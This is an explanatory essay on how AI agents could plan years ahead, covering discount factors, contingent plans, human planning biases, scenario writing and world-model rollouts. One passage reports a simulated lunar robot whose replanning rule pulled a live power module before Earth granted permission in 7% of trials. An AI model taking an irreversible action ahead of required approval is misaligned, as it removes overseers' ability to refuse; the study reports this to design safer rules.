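# How AI agents could plan years ahead, and what limits them

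## What planning years ahead requires

Planning means working out what an action would lead to before taking it. The planner is an agent, which in artificial intelligence means a system that pursues a goal by choosing actions, seeing some of what follows, and choosing again. A chess program is an agent, and so is a language model that edits a piece of software, runs the tests and edits again. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) observes that the tasks that language-model agents now do well have a clear goal, take a short spell of action and give quick feedback.

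An AI agent that planned years ahead would face two difficulties that a firm faces when it builds a factory. The firm pays for the factory long before the factory earns anything, so it has little chance to learn from its mistakes. It also pays before it knows how many people will want the product, so it may not know which choice is right when it has to choose.

### Three meanings of "horizon"

Writers on AI use "horizon" for at least three quantities, so readers easily mistake a claim about one for a claim about another.

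The *task time horizon*, defined in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of tasks an agent can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time the task took a person. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person needs; when the agent succeeds, it is typically several times faster. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

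The *planning horizon* is how far into the future a planner considers consequences. It can be much longer or shorter than the work itself. Signing a lease takes a minute but commits the signer for thirty years, while transcribing an archive may take a year and require no thought beyond the current page. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman give two business examples in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*: picking stocks today to maximise next week's return is a short-term goal, and devising a strategy to maximise a company's market value over a decade is a long-term one. Engineers often measure the horizon in steps, meaning the number of choices between an action and its reward, but steps are a poor guide to calendar time. The simulated company that Chen and colleagues built runs for 500 days in about seventy weekly rounds, and the agent can take any number of turns in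 each.

An agent can plan far enough ahead to include a distant outcome and still give it almost no weight. Agents that learn by trial and error usually multiply each reward by a *discount factor*, a number below one, for every step it lies in the future. If the factor is γ, a reward *r* that arrives after *t* steps counts as γ^*t* × *r*. With a factor of 0.99, a reward ten years away keeps about 90% of its value if each step is a year. If each step is a day, a reward one year away keeps under 3%, and one ten years away keeps too little to affect any decision. So an agent may do work that would take a person weeks without considering anything past the end of the job. It may also forecast a whole decade and then ignore the forecast when it chooses what to do.

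### What the agent does not know yet

An agent that runs a company or repairs a machine works under *partial observability*, meaning it cannot see everything that matters and must infer the rest from signals. In the simulation by Chen and colleagues, the agent never sees how satisfied its customers are, what they would be willing to pay, or when competitors will next act. It must infer these from billing records, cancellations, support requests and posts on a simulated social network. The agent thereby forms a *belief state*, the probabilities it gives to the possible states of the world after what it has seen.

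Facts that do not exist yet fit the same scheme. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) models a robot at an uncrewed Moon base that needs permission from Earth before it takes a spare power module out of a live unit. When the robot starts to plan, the flight controllers have not yet made a decision, but the model treats their answer as a settled fact that is hidden from the robot. The robot can uncover it by sending a request and waiting about five minutes. The request has a deadline because the reply must arrive before Earth drops out of view. A planning problem can include next year's demand or a court's ruling in much the same way, but the wait is then months or years, and often nobody can shorten it by asking.

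### Fixed plans, contingent plans and replanning

The simplest response to missing information is a *fixed plan*, a sequence of actions chosen now that the agent will follow whatever it learns later. Specialists call a fixed plan "conformant" if it reaches the goal from every possible starting situation. A *contingent plan* specifies in advance what the agent will do for each thing it may learn. *Reasoning and Planning with Sensing Actions, Incomplete Information, and Static Causal Laws* points out that some problems can be solved by a contingent plan but not by any fixed one.

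*Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (Brafman and Shani, 2014) describes a small puzzle that no fixed sequence of moves is sure to solve. An agent must cross a four-by-four grid from the bottom-left corner to the top-right. One monster is on one of two squares near the middle, and another is on one of the two squares beside the goal. The agent doesn't know which squares they are on, so there are four possible worlds. It cannot enter a monster's square. From a neighbouring square it can smell a monster but cannot tell the direction. Every route ends by passing through one of the two squares beside the goal, and either may hold a monster, so any route fixed in advance is blocked in some of the four worlds.

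A contingent plan does work. The agent walks up the left edge to a square that touches one of the two middle candidates and checks for a stench. Either result shows where the nearer monster is, which leaves two possible worlds. The agent then goes around on the free side to a square that touches one of the two candidates beside the goal, checks again, and reaches the goal through whichever candidate is free.

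Such a plan, written out in full, is a tree. Each node holds an action, each branch leaving the node represents a possible observation, and the agent follows the path that matches what it observes. If the agent has yet to learn *n* yes-or-no facts, the tree may need as many as 2^*n* paths, which is four for the puzzle and about a million for twenty facts. Brafman and Shani consider it impossible to generate the whole tree in advance for even moderately complex problems.

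The usual solution is *replanning*, which means making a new plan when information arrives, without having prepared for it. A typical replanner fills the gaps in its knowledge with assumptions, acts until an observation proves one of them false, and then plans again. This takes little computation and works well as long as a false assumption wastes only time. On the Moon base, a false assumption can also do permanent damage, because pulling the module out of a live unit ruins the connector, which the robot cannot mend. A replanner that assumes permission will pull the module before Earth has answered, and if Earth then refuses, no new plan can undo the damage. In 21,000 simulated trials with accurate sensors, Huang and colleagues found that one well-known replanning rule led to a hazardous action in 7% of trials, while their own rule led to none. Their rule also replans, and it acts on assumptions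 when a step is reversible, but it makes the robot check every precondition before an irreversible step.

### A plant that can be enlarged

Building a factory is also almost irreversible, and the missing information takes years to arrive. Suppose a firm must choose the size of a plant today. High and low demand are equally likely, and the firm will learn which it is in year 3. A large plant costs 100 million and earns 220 million if demand is high or 70 million if it is low. A small plant costs 50 million and earns 110 million if demand is high or 70 million if it is low. In year 3 the firm can expand the small plant for another 60 million, which raises its earnings to 220 million, but only if demand is high. For simplicity, future money is not discounted.

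| Plan | Profit if demand is high | Profit if demand is low | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build large | 120 | −30 | 45 |
| Build small, never expand | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Build small, always expand | 110 | −40 | 35 |
| Build small, expand only if demand is high | 110 | 20 | 65 |

Each expected profit is the average of the two figures to its left. Building large, never expanding and always expanding are fixed plans, and the best of them yields 45 million. Expanding only if demand is high, a contingent plan, yields 65 million, so the branch is worth 20 million. The gain comes from spending the extra 60 million only when demand is high, which is when expanding raises profit. It doesn't come from better forecasting, since the firm still thinks both levels of demand equally likely on the day it builds.

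The branch also changes what the firm should do on the first day. Someone who compares only the fixed plans will build the large plant and have nothing left to decide when the news about demand arrives. Replanning in year 3 does not reliably fix this. A replanner that assumes high demand also builds the large plant, since it would make 120, while a small plant expanded later would make 110. A replanner that assumes low demand builds the small plant, finds in half the cases that it was wrong, and expands. It gets the full 65, but only because its assumption happened to lead it to the plant that could be expanded.

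### When a distant future counts as concrete

Advice on long-term thinking often urges people to treat the distant future as something concrete. An AI agent does this if it meets three conditions: it represents the future in detail, it gives that future weight when comparing plans, and it acts differently today as a result. These conditions can be tested, and they don't depend on whether the agent imagines anything.

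Planning years ahead requires the details that distinguish futures calling for different actions. Suppose the firm's planning software blends high and low demand into a single future with average earnings. The large plant then shows a profit of 45, the small one 40 and the small one with expansion 35. These averages are correct, and the software recommends the large plant. It misses the better plan, which is to build the small plant and expand only if demand proves high, because in its single future the firm never learns anything new. A vivid description of the plant in year 10 would not fix this, but three facts would: demand has two possible levels, the firm finds out which in year 3, and it can still expand then.

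Being able to describe the distant future is separate from giving it weight in a decision. A language model might write persuasively about the market in 2036 and then recommend whatever improves this quarter's cash. An evaluator can check for this by changing the size of a distant payoff, keeping the near ones fixed, and seeing whether the agent ranks the plans differently.

To test whether expectations about the future affect an agent's present action, the evaluator changes one fact about the future, such as the cost of expansion in year 3, and checks whether the first move changes. If expansion costs *c*, the contingent plan is worth 95 − *c*/2, as long as expanding is worthwhile. When *c* is 60, the plan is worth 65. When *c* is 100, it is worth 45, which equals the large plant's value, and above 100 the large plant is better. So an agent that maximises expected profit should build small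 when it expects expansion to cost 60 and build large when it expects 105. An agent that builds small in both cases may simply prefer whatever is cheaper up front.

Barak and Edelman propose a looser criterion for goals, under which an agent's goal is whatever aim most simply explains what it did. This is a reasonable way to interpret past behavior, but a single history isn't enough to distinguish foresight from a habit that happened to pay off. Researchers can tell the two apart in a simulation by changing later events and running the agent again, but they can't rerun a decade in the real world.

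An agent could meet all three conditions and still plan badly, because the future it represents may not happen. The plant example has one unknown with two possible values, a known date when the answer will arrive, and a known cost of acting on it. A real firm planning ten years ahead faces dozens of unknowns, knows when only a few of them will be resolved, and will meet some events that nobody anticipated. Barak and Edelman, who doubt that an AI chief executive would have much advantage over a human one, argue that chaos in the real world makes strategies built on complex branching trees far less useful.

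The plant example gives some reason to resist that conclusion. The branch was worth having because the firm was uncertain about demand. A firm that knew whether demand would be high or low would choose a large or small plant at the start and have no reason to revisit the decision. But the firm also had to foresee what it might learn, recognise the news when it came, and still be free to act on it. Whether gains like the 20 million are realistic outside the example depends on how often all of these conditions hold over years and across many branches, which is disputed.

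## Why people find it hard

In an online discussion about how soon powerful AI might arrive, one commenter said that most people they knew thought about today and the next month, and occasionally the next year, but very rarely acted on a plan that spanned decades. Another commenter admitted to having no ten-year or fifty-year plan apart from general savings. These are only anecdotes, and a proper test would take decades. Psychologists and economists have instead studied parts of long-term planning, mostly in sessions that last minutes. Some of their findings have held up much better than others, and the best-known explanation of why the far future seems vague is the most in doubt.

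### Picturing distant events

In *Temporal Construal* (2003), Trope and Liberman proposed that people represent a distant event by a few abstract features that convey its essence, and fill in incidental details as it gets closer. A guest thinking about a wedding a year away pictures well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love. The day before, the same guest is working out what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. Trope and Liberman called this construal-level theory, and in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010) they extended it to distance in space, social distance and unlikely events.

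The economist Robin Hanson, in *Near-Far Summary*, popularised the theory as a contrast between "near" and "far" modes of thought, in which each feature brings to mind others of the same mode. LessWrong's *near far thinking* classes concrete, context-dependent detail as near, and schematic features and confident predictions as far. Hanson credits far thinking with flexibility and self-control but also considers it more deluded. If he is right, a ten-year plan will tend to be both vague and overconfident, which would make it hard to notice where it should branch.

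The evidence for the theory is much weaker than its influence suggests. A common test uses a questionnaire that lists everyday activities and offers two descriptions of each. For locking a door, the concrete option is "putting a key in the lock" and the abstract one is "securing the house". In a 1998 experiment, Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 such activities either tomorrow or next year. The next-year group chose more abstract descriptions, with an effect size of *d* = 0.92. (The measure *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small.)

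Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, repeated the experiment as part of a project in which 78 laboratories tested 11,775 people. About 2,900 of them did the version comparing tomorrow with next year. The effect was in the predicted direction but small (*d* = 0.08, 95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.16). People who imagined next year picked an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, against 9.09 for tomorrow. Distance in space and low likelihood had even smaller effects, which were not distinguishable from zero. Social distance had an effect opposite to the prediction, but it disappeared once the researchers accounted for people finding the abstract descriptions more flattering and preferring to apply them to someone like themselves.

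An experiment would need about 4,900 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.08, but the median earlier experiment in this literature had 70. In a wider check, described in the conference presentation *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), researchers repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies with 6,513 people in all, and 19 failed to replicate.

The theory still has defenders. Calderon and colleagues published their report in a journal in April 2026, and the journal also published two commentaries on it. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* objects that many participants were inattentive or not native speakers of the study's language, and that some translations lost the materials' meaning. It also reports a reanalysis and a new experiment, both of which found an effect of distance in time. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological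 Theories* raises further questions about measurement and argues against treating the result as a simple pass or fail.

Inattention is a reasonable concern because 21.5% of the people in the time experiment could not say afterwards when they had been asked to imagine the activities. But when Calderon and colleagues left those people out, the estimate stayed at 0.08. Allowing for the flattering descriptions raised it only to 0.12. The questionnaire can detect abstract thinking, because in an earlier test people's scores changed strongly when researchers directly told them to think abstractly or concretely.

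A better reason for caution is that the questionnaire asks about the purpose of an action and the means of doing it. A planner needs the details that distinguish one possible future from another, and the experiment did not measure whether people leave those out. Painting a room next year is also not much like building a factory that will open in five years. People may well picture the distant future in too little detail to plan for it, but these experiments give little support to the idea that distance alone is the cause.

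### Waiting for later rewards

The evidence that people discount later rewards is much firmer. In a typical experiment, a participant chooses repeatedly between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later, and the researcher works out how fast a reward loses value as the delay grows. People's choices usually fit a hyperbolic curve better than the constant discount factor that most artificial agents use. On the hyperbolic curve, a reward *A* after a delay *D* is worth *A* / (1 + *kD*), where a larger *k* means a more impatient person.

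The shape of the curve matters for long plans because it lets preferences reverse. Someone with a *k* of 0.02 per day who can have 70 now or 100 in thirty days will take the 70, because the 100 is worth only 62.5 to them today. If both payments are pushed back by a year, the 70 is worth about 8.4 today and the 100 about 11.2, so they intend to wait for the 100. When the year is up, they will change their mind. This can't happen with a constant discount factor, because an extra year shrinks both values in the same proportion. A hyperbolic discounter can therefore sincerely make a patient plan and then abandon it when the first sacrifice is due.

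Imagining a specific event in one's own future, which psychologists call *episodic future thinking*, makes people more patient. In *Episodic future thinking reduces reward delay discounting*, Peters and Büchel (2010) asked people to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. In some trials, the screen showed a reminder of a real event in the participant's own life. People chose the later reward more often in those trials, and the effect was larger in those who reported more spontaneous imagery.

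Later studies have mostly agreed. *Episodic future thinking reduces temporal discounting in healthy adolescents* (Bromberg, Lobatcheva and Peters, 2017) found an effect of 0.44 among 44 teenagers, each compared with their own choices in control trials. A 2022 meta-analysis by Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit pooled 174 effect sizes from 48 articles and also found an average of 0.44, which stayed above zero after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

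The imagined event has to be in the future. *Putting prospection into practice*, a review of methods, describes an experiment by Lin and Epstein in which people who imagined future events discounted less than people who imagined present ones, whether the events were pleasant or neutral. Recalling past events does not work nearly as well. *A fragile effect* (Duff, Olsen and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments on recall, in which the benefit appeared only with some measures of discounting and some comparison groups.

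It is less clear why imagining future events reduces discounting. In *Mix and Match*, O'Donnell, Hollis-Hansen and Epstein (2018) had 160 adults imagine either future or recent events, with timing that either matched the delays of the rewards on offer or didn't. Imagining future events reduced discounting, but matching the delays made no detectable difference. Matching should have mattered if imagining helped people better picture the day the money would arrive. This suggests that imagining a future event makes people give later rewards more weight in general, though Rösch and colleagues found larger effects when the event was related to the choice.

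Giving future rewards more weight is only part of what a planner needs to do. The participants in these experiments already knew what they would receive and when, and most made all their choices within one session. Nobody has shown that an hour of vivid imagining keeps a person on a ten-year plan, or helps them work out which plan is right.

### Estimating how long the work will take

A vivid picture can also mislead. In 1994 the psychologists Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 university students who were finishing their honours theses to predict when they would submit. On average, the students expected to take 34 days and took 55. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted. When asked to assume that everything went as badly as it possibly could, the students predicted an average of 49 days, which was still about a week too short.

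Kahneman and Tversky had already named this tendency the *planning fallacy*. People expect a project to go faster than similar projects have gone, even when they know how long those took. Buehler and colleagues looked for the cause by asking people to think aloud as they made predictions. People mostly described how they would carry out the task and seldom mentioned past experience. When the researchers had people recall earlier tasks and then work out how that experience applied to the present one, the optimism went away. Recalling the tasks alone did not help. People predicting when someone else would finish did not show this optimism.

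The same pattern has appeared with school assignments, tax returns, construction and software, but it doesn't hold for every task. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen reviewed research on time predictions in 2012 and found that people often overestimate how long very short tasks will take and underestimate long ones, so plans that span years will probably take longer than expected.

A late finish does more damage to a contingent plan than to a thesis, because the plan's branches depend on dates. Suppose the firm in the earlier example builds the small plant, but construction runs late and the plant opens in year 4. In year 3, the firm has no sales of its own to judge demand by, so it must either expand without knowing demand or miss the chance. The plan's logic was sound, but its value depended on an estimate of construction time, which is the kind of estimate people reliably get wrong.

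### Thinking through each case

Even a planner with all the dates right has to ask what it would do in each possible case. Tversky and Shafir showed in 1992 that people often don't. They asked students to imagine that they had just taken a tough exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. The offer was about to expire, but they could pay a non-refundable $5 to keep it open until after the exam results came out. Each student read one of three versions of the story.

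| What the student knew | Bought the holiday | Declined it | Paid $5 to decide later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 54% | 16% | 30% |
| Failed the exam | 57% | 12% | 31% |
| Result not yet known | 32% | 7% | 61% |

Most students who knew their result bought the holiday, whether they had passed or failed, but most of those who did not know paid to wait for the result. Tversky and Shafir called this the *disjunction effect*. They argued that people who pass have one reason to go (to celebrate) and people who fail have another (to console themselves), but people who do not yet know the result have no definite reason.

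In the plant example, waiting for news about demand was worth 20 million because the news would change what the firm did. A student who would buy the holiday whether they passed or failed gets nothing for the $5. The table doesn't prove that any particular student made this mistake, because different students read each version. A student who wanted the holiday only after a pass would also be right to wait. But such students could explain the whole result only if a large share of the group wanted the holiday after one exam result and not the other.

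Ziano and colleagues closely replicated the holiday experiment in 2021 with 890 people recruited online, and found an effect at least as large as the original. They also repeated a companion experiment, in which people decide whether to take a second gamble before they know how the first turned out, but did not find a reliable effect. Other researchers had also failed to reproduce the gamble result. So people pay for useless information in at least one setting, but uncertainty does not disrupt every choice.

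Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa asked in 2019 whether people make mistakes because they have to work through several cases or because they don't know which case is real. They used a puzzle about buying a company. The owner knows the company's value and will accept any price at or above it. The buyer doesn't know the value but can increase it by 50% after buying. Suppose the value is equally likely to be 20 or 120. A bid of 20 succeeds only if the company is worth 20. The company then becomes worth 30, so the buyer gains 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average gain of 5. A bid of 120 always succeeds, but the buyer loses 90 if the company was worth 20 and gains 60 if it was worth 120, an average loss of 15. The buyer should therefore bid 20, but many people bid far more.

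The economists then removed the uncertainty by having the buyer name a single price for two companies, one of each value. The sums were the same as before, since each price still won or lost the same companies, but people did markedly better. Part of the difficulty is therefore uncertainty itself. People can keep two cases in mind when both are real, but lose track when only one will turn out to be. This suggests that human planners might do better if they treated high demand and low demand as two actual markets that the same plant must serve.

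### Looking only a few moves ahead

The choices so far involved one or two steps, but in 2012 Huys and colleagues studied longer sequences. Participants moved among six boxes on a screen, with two possible moves from each box. Each move gained or lost them a known amount, and they tried to find the most profitable sequence of up to eight moves. Eight moves with two options each make 256 sequences, far too many to check in the few seconds allowed.

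People coped by ignoring parts of the tree. They stopped considering a sequence once it reached a large loss, even when bigger gains lay beyond it. Computer scientists call this *pruning*, and it is often sensible. A comparison between groups showed that this habit was a reflex. One group faced a large loss of 140, which the best sequences avoided, while another faced a loss of 70, which the best sequence sometimes included. Both groups pruned to about the same extent. In a 2015 follow-up, Huys and colleagues saw the pruning again and also found that people broke long sequences into short fragments, which they solved separately and reused.

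Nearly every long-term investment begins with a loss. The small plant costs 50 million before it earns anything, so a planner who pruned at that point would never consider the later branch that makes the plant worth building. But the experiment shows what people do in their heads under time pressure. Firms have months and spreadsheets, and they do build factories, so it would be rash to blame a company's timid strategy on pruning.

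Practice makes people look further ahead. In 2023 van Opheusden and colleagues studied a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. They fitted a computer model of search to players' moves and used it to infer how far ahead each person was looking. Stronger players looked further ahead, and players improved at this as they practised. The link with skill appeared both in the laboratory and in data from more than a million users of a mobile app. These estimates come from the model rather than direct observation, but the agreement between two such different groups of players makes them more believable.

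This kind of learning needs many attempts with quick results. An app user can finish dozens of games in a week, while an executive may complete three or four ten-year plans in a career, each in a different market. The executive gets too little feedback to improve in the same way.

### Which of these limits a machine would share

Three of the five difficulties come mainly from the human mind. A program can apply the same discount factor on every day of a plan, so its preferences need not reverse when the first payment is due. It can base its schedule on how long past projects took, if somebody has kept records. It can also work out the best action for every case on a short list, and averaging over two possible companies takes the same arithmetic as totalling over two real ones. The program can still plan badly, because its constant discount factor may be too low, and a project that is the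 first of its kind has no similar past projects on which to base a schedule.

People's pictures of the distant future lack detail mostly because the details are hard to know in advance. According to *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, the general features of a situation change less over distance than the details do, which might make abstraction sensible regardless of how often people resort to it in experiments. A firm can be fairly sure that it will have customers in ten years but has no idea who they will be. A machine that supplied their names would be making them up. How much of the future anyone can know in advance is a separate question from how well they picture it.

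People search only a few steps ahead partly because of their own limits and partly because the problem is hard. A computer can search far deeper than a person and doesn't have to abandon a path when it reaches a loss. But if each unknown yes-or-no fact doubles the number of paths, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more facts in the same time. It still has to skip most of the paths, and at best its designers can give it a better rule for choosing which to skip than "stop at the first large loss".

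Language models complicate this division because they learn from human writing, which is full of optimistic schedules and confident talk about a vague future. A model trained to predict that writing may pick up the same habits, although nothing in the hardware requires them. These habits are hard to test for because textbooks print the Hawaii problem with its explanation, so a model that answers it correctly may only be repeating what it has read. A better test would use a new problem with the same structure and check whether the model pays for news that could not change its decision.

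## Giving an agent concrete pictures of distant futures

An agent that plans years ahead needs a set of futures to plan for. Most futures anyone could write down are useless to it because it would do the same thing today in all of them.

### From an uncertain future to a decision today

The work starts with finding the uncertainties that could change today's choice. The firm in the plant example can do this by varying each one and recomputing what its plans are worth. If the chance of high demand is *p* instead of one half, building small and expanding only if demand is high is worth 20 + 90*p*, and building large is worth −30 + 150*p*. Building large is better only when *p* exceeds about 83%. So the firm doesn't need to settle whether the chance is 40% or 60%, but it should carefully examine any reason to think high demand is nearly certain.

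A similar test shows how far ahead to look. *How long is long enough?* (2024), a paper on scheduling energy storage, defines a "forecast horizon" as a period long enough that the best near-term decisions stay the same however prices change afterwards. A plant that takes years to recover its cost has a forecast horizon of years.

Each added uncertainty multiplies the number of combinations, so the list of uncertainties has to be short. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, estimates that people can reason through the combinations by hand for at most roughly four to six uncertainties. Its review of scenario studies about AI includes one by Hua and Belfield with 486 combinations and one by Kilian and colleagues with more than 15 million. Hua and Belfield examined each uncertainty separately to deal with the number of combinations, but this hides any effect that appears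 only when two uncertainties interact.

The next step is to include dates and causes in each future. If a future says "In year 2 a new building code requires the product, and by the end of year 3 orders have doubled", the firm knows what to watch for and when. "Strong growth" is too vague to act on.

Then the firm simulates how each future comes about, event by event from today. If a building code raises demand across the whole industry, every producer will want to expand in year 3 and contractors will raise their prices. If that pushes the cost of expansion above 100 million, the firm should build large from the start, as the earlier calculation showed. A firm that considered demand and construction costs separately would miss this.

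A consistency check removes stories whose events could not happen together, such as an industry-wide slump in which every contractor is too busy to take the job. The firm then assigns probabilities to the remaining futures. Finally, for each future, it asks what it would do today if it knew that future was coming. For the building-code future, it might build large or sign a fixed-price contract for the expansion now. If a future leads to the same answer as every other, the firm can drop it from the list.

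### Scenarios that people write

People have done most of this by hand for half a century, in what is called scenario planning. In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Shell wrote a set of possible futures, ranging from producer states restricting supply to continued growth without a crisis. When the oil embargo came in 1973, Shell's leaders had already thought through a supply disruption, as Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi recount in *Polyscene* (2026). Practitioners want each scenario to be plausible, internally consistent, relevant to the decision and a challenge to what the organisation expects. They also want the scenarios to differ in structure rather than be small variations on one base case.

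People can raise considerations that no model includes, and taking part changes how they think. *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, by Persson, Amann and colleagues, describes participation as key to giving people ownership of the results. The people who must approve an AI agent's plan might need this sense of ownership, even though the agent doesn't.

Scenario planning has considerable drawbacks. According to Abdelwahed and colleagues, a workshop covers only the factors it has time for, produces three to five stories, and is too laborious to repeat whenever conditions change. There is mixed evidence on whether scenario planning counters the biases of the experts in the room, as it is meant to. It also usually treats all its scenarios as equally plausible, which is little help to a firm that must decide how much to spend on each possibility. Shell's success is a single case, and it is famous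 partly because the embargo happened.

Abdelwahed and colleagues automated the procedure. An analyst lists possible events, what each one requires and changes, and the rules every story must follow. In their simplified version of the Shell exercise, one rule is that an embargo can stay in force only while the oil cartel is united. A solver then finds one story for each distinct outcome reachable within a set number of events. The Shell model allows 14 sequences of up to three events, and the rules exclude all but two: a war followed by an embargo, and a split in the cartel followed by growth.

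They also ran the program on relations among six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021. Across the eight stories it produced, five of the 15 pairs of countries went to war. Three wars broke out among those countries over the next five years, and the stories included all three. A similar exercise on the Suez Canal included the blockage of March 2021 and the rerouting of container ships from late 2023, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024.

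This is one of the few tests of generated futures that cover years. But the researchers published their rules in 2026, after the wars, and knew about them when choosing which countries and events to include. The result shows that a small set of stories can contain what really happened, but not that an analyst in 2021 would have written the same rules.

### Rollouts of a learned world model

An agent uses a *world model* to predict how the world changes in response to its actions. A learned world model is trained on records of past actions and their results. To look further ahead, the agent repeatedly feeds the model's prediction back in as the next starting point. Researchers call this a *rollout*.

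*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained such models on records from the simulated company built by Chen and colleagues. The models predicted the company's cash, subscribers, business customers and open issues, and the researchers scored these predictions out of 100.

| Method | One step ahead | Ten steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last known values | 90.1 | 59.2 |
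| Feed each prediction back in | 92.5 | 70.3 |
| Predict all the changes in one pass | 93.8 | 81.7 |

The best model hardly improves on assuming that nothing changes when it predicts one step ahead. Its advantage appears in predictions further ahead, partly because its design avoids using its own predictions as input as if they were facts about the company.

A planner also needs predictions that depend on its own actions. Wang and colleagues split one company history into branches, such as aggressive growth and cost cutting, and gave each model the actions from only one branch. Their one-pass model was the only one whose predictions reliably moved towards the outcome of the branch it was given. A model that predicts much the same future whatever the firm does may be useless for choosing a plan, even if it scores well on average.

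World models can compare thousands of action sequences, which no workshop can. But they need a lot of data, and a real firm has only one history, much of it from markets that no longer exist. The time covered is also short, since the ten steps in this experiment would span only ten weeks even if each lasted a simulated week.

### Scenarios that a language model writes

A language model can draft a ten-year story in under a minute without any records from the firm. *Outsmarting uncertainty*, from the Queensland University of Technology, puts the saving from using generative AI in strategic foresight at 60%. Quick drafts are useful if they are good, but the evidence on their quality is patchy.

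In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), 45 workers rated generated scenarios about the risks of AI agents in their own jobs, giving them 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility but only about 3 for originality and rarity. A language model rated the scenarios 4.81 for plausibility and 1.28 for rarity, so an automated judge would have passed nearly all of them as plausible. Nobody has yet checked whether the events they describe happen.

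Lack of variety is a bigger worry, because ten scenarios that describe the same future are little more useful than one. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that language models repeat themselves on open-ended questions and also give answers similar to those of other models. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) extended this to 23 models in 13 languages. The average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model and 0.750 between answers from different models, on a scale where identical answers score 1.

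Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think the original finding is overstated. Answers resemble each other simply because they answer the same question. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above the similarity level that *Artificial Hivemind* treated as a sign of convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. They leave open whether the hivemind is real, and neither group tested ten-year scenarios.

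Either way, a planner can easily remedy this by using several models and explicitly asking for differences. Better still, it can fix the outcomes first, as the solver for the Shell exercise does, and have the language model write how each one might come about. Someone must then check the drafts, since Abdelwahed and colleagues note that such narratives read smoothly but often contradict themselves. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (Bertolotti and Mari, 2025), in which language models played a panel of experts, lists two more problems: the models' knowledge stops at a cutoff date, and the results are sensitive to the starting conditions. A story about year 10 can therefore start from an incorrect description of the present.

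How people use the drafts also matters. Zoccarato, Toletti and Lettieri (2025), in *Envisioning the Future Using Generative AI*, found that some innovation managers delegated all scenario writing to ChatGPT, some used it to retrieve information, and some used it to confirm what they already believed. The last group got scenarios that reinforced their beliefs instead of challenging them.

### Why a detailed future seems likelier than it is

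Adding detail makes far-mode thinking less vague, but it can also make a future seem more likely than it is. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group's typical estimate was about three times as high, even though the two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made the story easier to believe.

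Tversky and Kahneman published this in 1983 and called it the *conjunction fallacy*. It is a serious problem for anyone who writes long scenarios. A story with ten details, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has about an 11% chance of being entirely true. The building-code story may persuade the firm's board that demand will be high, even though it describes only one of many routes to high demand.

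The remedy is to assign probabilities to the facts that decide the plan and use the stories only as illustrations. The firm needs the chance that demand is high by year 3 from any cause, rather than the chance of one story in which a building code passes in the spring and a rival goes bankrupt in the autumn.

Language models may or may not share this weakness, and the standard test is a poor way to find out. It describes a woman called Linda and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested an AI decision model called Jev on an original and an edited version of a problem of this kind. Jev was right all 500 times on the original and wrong all 500 times on the edited version. It seems to have memorised the answer to the original, and a planner that asked such a model to rank its scenarios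 could easily fund the best-told one instead of the most likely one.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a model simulates a company one week at a time, and each week there is a 1% chance that the simulation permanently diverges from what actually happens. The chance that it still matches reality after ten years, or 520 weeks, is 0.99^520, or about 0.5%.

How bad this is depends on whether later steps enlarge or shrink an error. For *L* above one, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the error after *H* steps as roughly proportional to ε*L*^*H* / (*L* − 1), where ε is the largest error in a single step and *L* is the most by which a step can multiply an existing error. If each step is a week and *L* is 1.05, an error from the first week can be twelve times as large a year later. A mistake about a debt grows in this way as interest accumulates. If *L* is below one, old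 errors fade. For example, a mistake about March's stock levels may have vanished by December because the warehouse has been emptied and refilled.

Both patterns appear in experiments. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four world models on simple physical tasks. One was accurate at first, but its error grew exponentially as it predicted further ahead, while the others got worse much more slowly. On a task with a spinning object, the error fell, probably because the object came to rest. Wang and colleagues added a false weekly loss of $5,000 to their models' picture of the company. Accuracy fell by an average of 11.1 points for the model that reused its own predictions as input, and by 1.7 points for the one-pass model.

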